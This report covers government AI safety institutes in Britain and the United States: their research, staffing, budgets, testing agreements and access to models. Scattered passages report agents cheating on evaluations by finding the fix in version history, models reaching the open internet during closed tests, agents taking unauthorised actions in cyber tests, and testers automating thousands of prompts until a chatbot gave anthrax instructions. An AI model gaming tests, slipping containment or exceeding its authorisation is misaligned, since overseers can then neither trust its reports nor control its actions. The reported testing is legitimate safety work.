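# What government AI safety institutes research and build

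## What government AI safety institutes are and what counts as their own research

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, the month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States launched its own the same year. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The British and American institutes test models, advise their governments and share results with developers. They do not regulate, and companies do not need their approval to release a model.

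The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had assembled earlier in 2023. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff, £66m a year and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5bn.

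The Biden administration launched the American institute in 2023, according to Creative Collaboration's *Trump admin takes ‘safety’ out of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2025), and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been called CAISSI, with the final "SI" standing for "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that an executive order renamed AI "super intelligence" and that agencies such as NASA have been changing their documents to match, so the new name does not limit the centre to machines cleverer than people. Its present remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation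 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the state of international competition in AI.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The frontier moves quickly. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was by then about eight months old and well behind the best models. Definitions vary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, also includes narrow systems, built for a single task, if their potential for harm is high.

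DeepSeek V4 Pro is also an open-weight model, which means its developer has published its weights (the numbers set during training) and anyone can download and run it. CAISI could therefore test it on cloud processors without the developer's permission.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, issuing a command, receiving the result and then issuing the next command, often over many steps. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an agent against a simulated corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average.

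An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one in which staff and government partners wrote requests for help with crime, such as embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to make a larger set and put them to a variety of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests that the developer's training against such requests is weak. The institute acknowledges that the test is limited to text, to one request at a time, and to measuring willingness to help.

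A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different people can compare different models. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, each built on a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 24%. Evaluation is a broader term that also covers testing without a benchmark, such as when UK AISI's cyber specialists probe a model freely to see how much useful help they can get from it.

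Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train some into the model, so that it refuses to write an attack on a browser, for example. They add others, called system-level safeguards, around the model, such as a filter that blocks the request. In the Kimi K3 tests, the American closed-weight models ran with their system-level safeguards off because the testers wanted to see the models' maximum ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

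Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget so that a test shows a model's full ability. It can change a score even when the model stays the same. CAISI reports that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' results. It thinks the likely reasons are its instructions to the model, the software around the model and the cap on how much text the model may process.

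### Defining in-house research

In-house research is research that an institute's own staff design and carry out, which means they choose the question and method, do the work and analyse the results. It must produce a new finding or a new tool for getting one. The materials can come from anywhere. For example, an institute that tests a company's model on a university's puzzles with another government's software is still doing its own research if its staff decided what to measure and did the measuring.

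The distinction matters for understanding what influences these institutes, because a minister's priorities or a developer's refusal of access can affect an institute's choice of questions only where the institute makes that choice. Outsiders can apply the distinction only partly, because they see only part of the work. The AI Security Institute states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and its agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could serve both beneficial research and misuse.

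People confuse in-house research with four other things that the same institutes do, or that the public assumes they do.

Of an institute's other activities, funding is the easiest to mistake for its own research, because its name appears on the announcement. UK AISI offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic safety" in October 2024 and announced 20 recipients the following April, according to the AI Security Institute's list of posts. The institute chose the theme and the recipients, but the recipients do the research.

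Writing standards is different from doing research because a standard is an agreement about how to do something. CAISI's job is to work with NIST staff and help industry develop voluntary standards. Research can supply the reasons for a standard. In a CAISI research post, NIST described agents that were supposed to repair a piece of software but instead found information about its later state, including the repair, in the project's version history. That finding about what a score fails to measure could justify a standard requiring every tester to remove the version history first.

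The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", though it expected the research to inform regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute cannot order a company to hand over a model. It works under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and CAISSI's agreements with American developers are also voluntary. In October 2026, British ministers promised further protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro for *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

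Certifying a model would mean declaring that it has met a set requirement, so that a buyer or a minister could rely on the declaration. The founding paper also rules this out, stating that the institute does not designate any system as "safe" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The institute publishes assessments instead, and the one of Kimi K3 is typical. The model completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended business systems if given a way into the network and told to attack. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They took no position on whether Moonshot AI should publish the weights, which it planned to do within days.

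### Three hard cases

The Alignment Project is a fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15m from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27m and had announced its first 60 grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a moderation board then judged the full proposals. The winners include two Stanford physicists who want to make the outcome of AI training more predictable and a group of economists who apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems.

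These grants fall outside the definition of UK AISI's own research because the applicants proposed the questions and methods, and they do the work. The help with plans makes them harder to classify than ordinary grants. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also offers grant-holders an expert researcher from its alignment team to discuss ideas with throughout the project, but advising on an experiment isn't enough to make it the institute's own research. If a UK AISI researcher designed and ran part of a study, that part would fall inside the definition.

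The funding is another reason to distinguish the project's research from the institute's own. OpenAI gave £5.6m, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, so companies whose models UK AISI tests are helping to pay for research that it selects. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and he founded LawZero, one of the first recipients. None of this is evidence that anyone improperly influenced the choice of projects, but it creates different pressures from those on the institute's own laboratory work. The project is also less permanent than that work. The February announcements promised a second round that summer; by August the project's website listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

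The International AI Safety Report does not count as UK AISI's own research, although the institute has close ties to it. The British government commissioned the report, the Crown owns the copyright, and UK AISI lists the interim edition of May 2024 among its own posts. Nine UK AISI staff served on the secretariat of the 2026 edition, alongside five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. But PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes the secretariat's role as "operational support". Bengio, who chairs the report, led a team of independent writers who had full discretion over the content, and none of them has UK AISI as an affiliation. The report also falls outside the definition of research given above, because its purpose is to synthesise existing work. Any UK AISI measurements it cites still count as in-house research.

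CAISI's benchmarks are harder to sort, because here outsiders supplied the very tasks. CAISI used nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and had developed two of them. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, is CAISI's own from the start. CTF-Archive-Diamond is not: it consists of 285 difficult puzzles from a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. ("CTF" is short for "capture the flag", a kind of contest in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.)

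CTF-Archive-Diamond still counts as in-house. CAISI took the puzzles ready-made from the platform, but it chose which ones to use, turned them into a test of AI models, set the computing budget, ran the models and analysed the scores. Its use of an agent from Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, doesn't change this. For ExploitBench, it helps to consider the benchmark and the study separately. Carnegie Mellon made the benchmark and the two institutes used it unchanged, so only the study of Kimi K3 is theirs.

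The choice of tests can change the result. DeepSeek's model looked level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but the gap was about eight months on CAISI's suite, which included non-public tests. CAISI had committed to its suite beforehand, so it did not pick tests after seeing the results. However, nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and CAISI has yet to publish the full description it promised.

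The table sorts the institutes' main kinds of output by the same definition.

| Kind of output | Current example | In-house research? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Inspect, which UK AISI made open-source in April 2024 | Yes |
| Capability test | PortBench, by CAISI | Yes |
| Statistical method | CAISI's single capability scale for 35 models across 16 benchmarks | Yes |
| Assessment of one model | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes |
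| Joint testing report | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes, shared by two institutes |
| Note on testing methods | CAISI's post on agents that cheat in evaluations | Yes |
| Trend report | *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Yes |
| Voluntary standards | CAISSI's work with NIST staff to assist industry | No |
| Grants | The Alignment Project, February 2026 | No |
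| Synthesis of others' research | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues | No |

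## Why governments do their own AI research, and whom they can hire

A government that wants to know what AI models can do could ask the companies that make them, or pay a consultancy to test them. The argument for employing its own researchers has four premises:

1. Governments need to know what advanced models can do.
2. Developers and outside evaluators cannot be their only source.
3. The state can hire people who are able to find out.
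4. What those people find changes decisions.

### The argument and its weak points

Governments need to know what AI models can do mainly for national security reasons. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team that became UK AISI, wrote in its first progress report that a model approaching human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that a model better at biology could increase biological ones. Governments already have to defend against both. They have reason to test models before release, because waiting to see harm from a biological weapon would be too late. They can also watch for harm after release, and might learn more that way if, as former UK AISI senior adviser Peter Wallich argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, some risks surface only once companies and agencies are using a system. UK AISI regularly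 tests models that are already public, according to *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott, the institute's then director, and Leung, its chief technology officer.

Developers also test their own models, which the Taskforce criticised as "marking their own homework". A neutral party should do the testing, but it need not be a government. The Taskforce itself began by signing up outsiders, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. By late 2026 the heads of both companies were promoting independent evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) what role that leaves for government testing.

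Governments have a reason to test AI models themselves when the work requires security clearance. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon can require secret knowledge of how such weapons work. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews. Access to models is a weaker reason. A company can limit an evaluation firm's access or stop using the firm, but UK AISI and its American counterpart also test unreleased models only by agreement. The need for clearance supports government testing for weapons and cyber-attacks, but not a government laboratory for every question about AI. It also doesn't settle which agency should do the work. Gottheimer's bill would give it to the National Security Agency.

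Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Taskforce replied that this "cannot be true" if society is to cope with AI, but that doesn't show that a government can hire people who are good enough. The staff's later work is better evidence. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. A reporter watched four of them ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it gave them instructions. They still don't receive information about how developers train the leading models, so they are better placed to show that a safeguard fails than to explain why.

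The claim that the institutes' findings change government decisions has the least support. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers.

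British findings have had a clearer effect, at least on companies. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems his team reports and then report back. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found.

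The public record supports the premise for developers' repairs, but the premise remains mostly unproven for government policy because documented government decisions are much harder to find. Australia opened its own centre in 2026, the year after UK AISI's Jade Leung visited its leaders, but that suggests the institute's example influenced Australia, rather than any test result. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman leading the effort to establish CAISI in law, argued that the effort was urgent by citing an attack that one of OpenAI's models had carried out on another company, which OpenAI itself had disclosed. Ilott and Leung claim only that evaluations give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether to intervene. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so ministers may have acted on findings in private.

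### How Britain built its staff

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the £100m taskforce in June 2023. It sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after the work began, Hogarth reported that the team had more than 50 years of collective experience and that the state's capacity had grown by "an order-of-magnitude".

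His measure was generous, because it added up years of experience without giving the number of people, and some of the early recruits also worked for other employers. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how societies govern new technology, were to come on secondment to help design tests of social effects. Still, the department had gone from one specialist to a working team in under three months, and Hogarth planned to make it ten times larger.

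Political backing helped the team. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, and the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. But the team had to follow the same rules as the rest of the department, including Treasury spending controls, a conflict-of-interest policy and restrictions on the jobs people could take after leaving. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900bn.

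By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models. In May 2026 the newspaper reported that the institute had roughly 100 staff and £360m in government backing. The institute gives a similar figure for its technical staff alone, excluding its policy and operations teams. The £360m must cover several years, since it is more than five times the annual budget.

### Pay, rules, clearance and computing power

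UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year. *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute's recruitment page, explains that the salary for a technical post consists of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. AI companies pay much more, and many of the staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. The institute has instead attracted them with benefits that are hard to get elsewhere: early access to several companies' models, opportunities to publish, and freedom from having to ship a product.

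Recruitment rules were easier to change. British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, which can be slow. The AI specialists the institute wanted were used to starting a job one week after applying. In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring and can legally exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the two bodies then piloted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified types of role without open competition, as long as it followed an agreed process of technical and behavioural interviews.

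The Commission monitored the results, expanded the pilot and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. As a safeguard, it publishes every exception it approves for senior posts (Pay Band 2 and above). It does not say how long hiring now takes, but technical candidates still go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, so the process probably takes more than a week.

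These exceptions also avoid a problem Wallich describes. Civil-service recruiters often hide candidates' names and have panels score everyone in a standard way. This is meant to be fair, but he thinks it can make unusual technical talent harder to spot. In a small field, a candidate's name may be the quickest guide to their past work.

Wallich also says that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. Of all the constraints, this one shows the least sign of a remedy. The Commission's exceptions cover recruitment to the civil service but not promotion within it. The institute promises talented recruits that they will "own important problems early", but that responsibility does not necessarily come with a higher grade.

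Security clearance restricts what people can do once they arrive. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. Not every role needs vetting, so a researcher can move from California and start work on an unclassified project. They may still be unable to explain the results in a classified meeting, where ministers and intelligence officials might need the explanation.

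Britain has come closest to removing the constraint on computing power. The Taskforce set out to give its researchers the resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, and it started with help from the data science team at 10 Downing Street. UK AISI has priority access to public computing. It still has less computing power than the companies, but testing a finished model takes far less than training one.

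### The American centre

Federal pay limits look similar to Britain's. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a report from a think tank that supports the Trump administration, gives the 2025 ceiling for ordinary federal salaries as $195,200. UK AISI's £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026. Bonuses can raise a federal employee's pay to $250,600, and the government can pay more for posts it designates as critical. The think tank puts median pay for software engineers in the industry at over $500,000.

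The American centre has only 20 to 30 full-time staff. Its budget is a more likely reason than its pay ceiling, which is close to UK AISI's. Paying 30 people $195,200 each would cost $5.9m, more than half of a $10m annual appropriation, before any spending on computing. Paying 100 people £145,000 each would cost £14.5m, less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

The $10m comes from the statement that accompanied Congress's spending bill for fiscal 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, the statement directs at least $55m to NIST's AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10m going through the centre. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10m loan from a government technology fund,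 spread over two years, so it has about $15m for 2026. Published comparisons with UK AISI differ because only some count the loan. Associated Press leaves it out and gives the centre about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer includes it and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much.

The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11m to $28m in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut funding for laboratory programmes at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $844m to $729m.

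Through 2028, agencies may fill technical AI posts without most of the usual ranking procedures, and they can borrow staff from universities and non-profits, so hiring law is less of an obstacle than its reputation suggests. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* nevertheless finds that hiring typically takes months, partly because of security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules. Recruits from industry may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, as Hogarth did in Britain. That could cost someone whose wealth is mostly shares in a fast-growing AI company far more than the pay cut.

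The centre also has no basis in statute. The executive branch created it, so a president could abolish it or change its purpose without Congress. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish it in law and provide $20m a year. He believes the centre needs about $100m, and offered an amendment to that effect before withdrawing it. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. The bill would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at executive pay rates, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. In the Senate, a bipartisan bill introduced in February 2026 would also establish the centre in law and make it easier to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

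Neither bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the House committee's AI bills had reached the floor, though Obernolte thought a combined bill might be ready for a vote in December. Any bill Congress does not pass by early January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That need not hurt the centre's chances, since the science committee's senior Democrat has said she would have supported the $100m.

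A statute might make jobs at the American centre more attractive by making them more secure, which matters when the centre has no permanent director. It would not give the centre's findings more force, because H.R. 9363 forbids the centre to regulate. A statute is also not essential for growth. UK AISI has become several times larger than the American centre while still relying on voluntary agreements, although Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the British government planned to give their institute a legal footing.

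### What kind of research the constraints favour

Both countries now recruit people who expect to leave. Some UK AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty", and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the same phrase when he told Congress what CAISI needed. The Civil Service Commission describes its exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". The US Tech Force, a federal programme announced in December 2025 that could supply staff to CAISI, offers terms of one to two years. UK AISI's recruitment page carries endorsements from a former chief scientist and a former research director.

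We can only infer how this affects the choice of research. Someone who plans to stay for two years has good reason to pick a project that produces a result within months, preferably one that will impress a later employer. Attacking a new model's safeguards fits well, since Davies's team needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Assessing a single model is also quick, and UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it. The same person has less reason to follow a group of users for five years or to maintain an old test so that its results stay comparable.

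Staff turnover doesn't necessarily prevent an institute from doing long projects. UK AISI's first sets of tests took thousands of hours to build. It has also run experiments that compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, which take patience to organise. An institute can keep a long project going as people leave if it has enough permanent staff to take over the work, which is much harder with 20 to 30 people than with 100.

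The low pay probably influences the agenda too. People who give up much higher salaries to work for a government are likely to care a lot about the dangers of AI, and may prefer to study catastrophic risks over everyday ones like unfair lending decisions. But ministers have also asked for work on weapons and cyber-attacks, so no one can say how much of the agenda comes from the staff. Security clearance rules may also divide the work, with recent arrivals from abroad doing research the institute can publish and long-term residents doing more of the secret work.

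In America, the number of assignments may matter more than how long staff stay. According to the America First Policy Institute, the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI a part in 15 activities, ranging from testing Chinese models for political bias to helping organise a hackathon. Only one, a collaboration with two other agencies on understanding and controlling AI systems, is plainly basic research. CAISI has at most two people per activity, so urgent requests from other parts of government are likely to crowd out questions that take years to answer.

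## Testing models before release: what access gives and withholds

Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release. UK AISI and its American counterpart need it to study a closed model early, but neither can demand it. What they learn depends on the terms of access: how early they get the model and for how long, which version they get, which safeguards the developer has switched off, and how much of the model's reasoning and internal workings they can see. The terms also determine what they may publish.

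### The terms of access

Early access gives the developer time to act on the results. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. They also received early safeguards and data from its classifiers, the filters that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

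The US government now invites developers to provide their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. A draft of the policy had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but it is short for an experiment that compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, because testers must first recruit participants.

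A developer can keep changing a model while testers work on it, so results from an early version may not hold for the finished product. Safeguards can also make a model refuse tasks it is able to do, so developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed.

Testers with the least access to a model see only its answers. A developer can also show them the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can help them tell whether the model tried and failed at a task or held back. Testers with the most access can see the model's internal calculations.

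Institutes rarely have the right to publish everything they find. Ilott and Leung explain that UK AISI cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. When a New York Times reporter watched UK AISI staff get instructions for anthrax out of a chatbot, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. American policy subjects the government's access to nondisclosure requirements, which keep both the developer's intellectual property and dangerous details confidential.

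Ordinary API access gives an institute much less. An API, or application programming interface, lets paying customers send requests to a model already on sale, so the institute gets the same version, with the same safeguards, as everyone else.

An audit requires more than pre-deployment access to a model. Auditors check whether a company does what it claims to do, so they also need its records and staff. OpenAI announced something close to an audit when it signed agreements with four independent evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and can talk to engineers. One of the four, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI linked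 the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

### The agreements with developers

The American institute made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. British-American tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 followed.

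On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's AI Action Plan. The announcement does not list which terms changed, but the stated aims had moved towards national security and competition with other countries. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and testing after release. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counts five major companies in the arrangement.

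CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. UK AISI's then director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The totals aren't directly comparable, since an institute can evaluate one model several times.

Britain's agreements with AI developers cover research as well as testing. The government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, and all three include commitments to work with UK AISI. In late 2025 the institute began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. Its subjects include monitoring a model's chain of thought and AI's effects on people's emotions and the economy. This research has little to do with whether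 a particular model is ready for launch, and such a partnership could continue even if a developer withheld its next model from testing.

### The American framework and whether it binds anyone

The current American framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the process:

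1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

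Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order does not expressly state what the 30 days are for. Press reports suggest that officials want time to find and fix weaknesses before the model is public.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. The framework covers only cyber-attacks, so tests of biological and chemical risks still depend on CAISI's separate agreements. The White House does not plan to publish it. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework lets companies submit closed models voluntarily and does not restrict released open models.

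CAISI has only a small role in this process. The order requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but the NSA makes the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

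The order does not require developers to submit models, and one clause prevents it from being read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval before release. But the government has other powers that are binding, and it used one ten days later. On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to end the dispute.

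OpenAI made the next concession on 26 June, when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The administration approved a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law and that the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer.

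"Licensing" describes the events of June better than it describes the framework. Under the framework, a developer that declines a test breaks no rule and needs no certificate to launch. But it has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next, so its consent is not entirely free. Some developers would apparently prefer a clear obligation. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for a law requiring CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. Such a law might also benefit OpenAI commercially, because large companies can afford compulsory reviews more easily than small ones.

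Britain has no comparable powers over the American companies whose models it most wants to test. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. UK AISI wrote in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### What the institutes do not see

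Developers do not tell UK AISI how they train the leading models, so OpenAI's four private evaluators will see things that the institute does not. If a model behaves deceptively in a test, an evaluator with the training data and a series of checkpoints can look for when the behaviour began. An institute with only the finished model can show that the behaviour exists and try to find what triggers it.

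Testing shortly before release also misses what happens during development, and this gap has grown as developers run more capable agents inside their own companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. A government check in the last month before launch cannot prevent such accidents. UK AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and it proposes to work with developers on better practices.

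These gaps are a good reason to take Ilott and Leung literally when they write that the tests are not "government safety certificates". When a developer advertises that the institute tested its model, customers learn only that the test took place, and the institute may have found serious flaws.

### Does dependence on access change the research?

Critics of voluntary testing suspect that it compromises the testers. Developers choose whether to share their models and can stop sharing them. An institute that fears losing access might avoid questions or bury findings that would annoy developers.

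Access is clearly voluntary in Britain. It is less voluntary for CAISI because American companies are under pressure to grant it, but that pressure protects CAISI's access only while the White House wants the tests done. The main exception in both countries is open-weight models, which an institute can test without permission. NIST lists evaluations of models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

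Developers can also withdraw access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first, although the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it. This was apparently the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

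The best explanation so far comes from a Politico report, relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

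That request would delay British tests rather than forbid them, but if the American review lasts until launch day, the delay has the same effect as a refusal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that nobody outside the process can tell whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

UK AISI had also given Anthropic a reason to be annoyed. In late July, the institute ran 122 cyber tests and recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It published the results and found no real-world harm. The White House request fits the evidence better than retaliation as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, because OpenAI, whose model was in the same tests, still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that the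 request was the reason.

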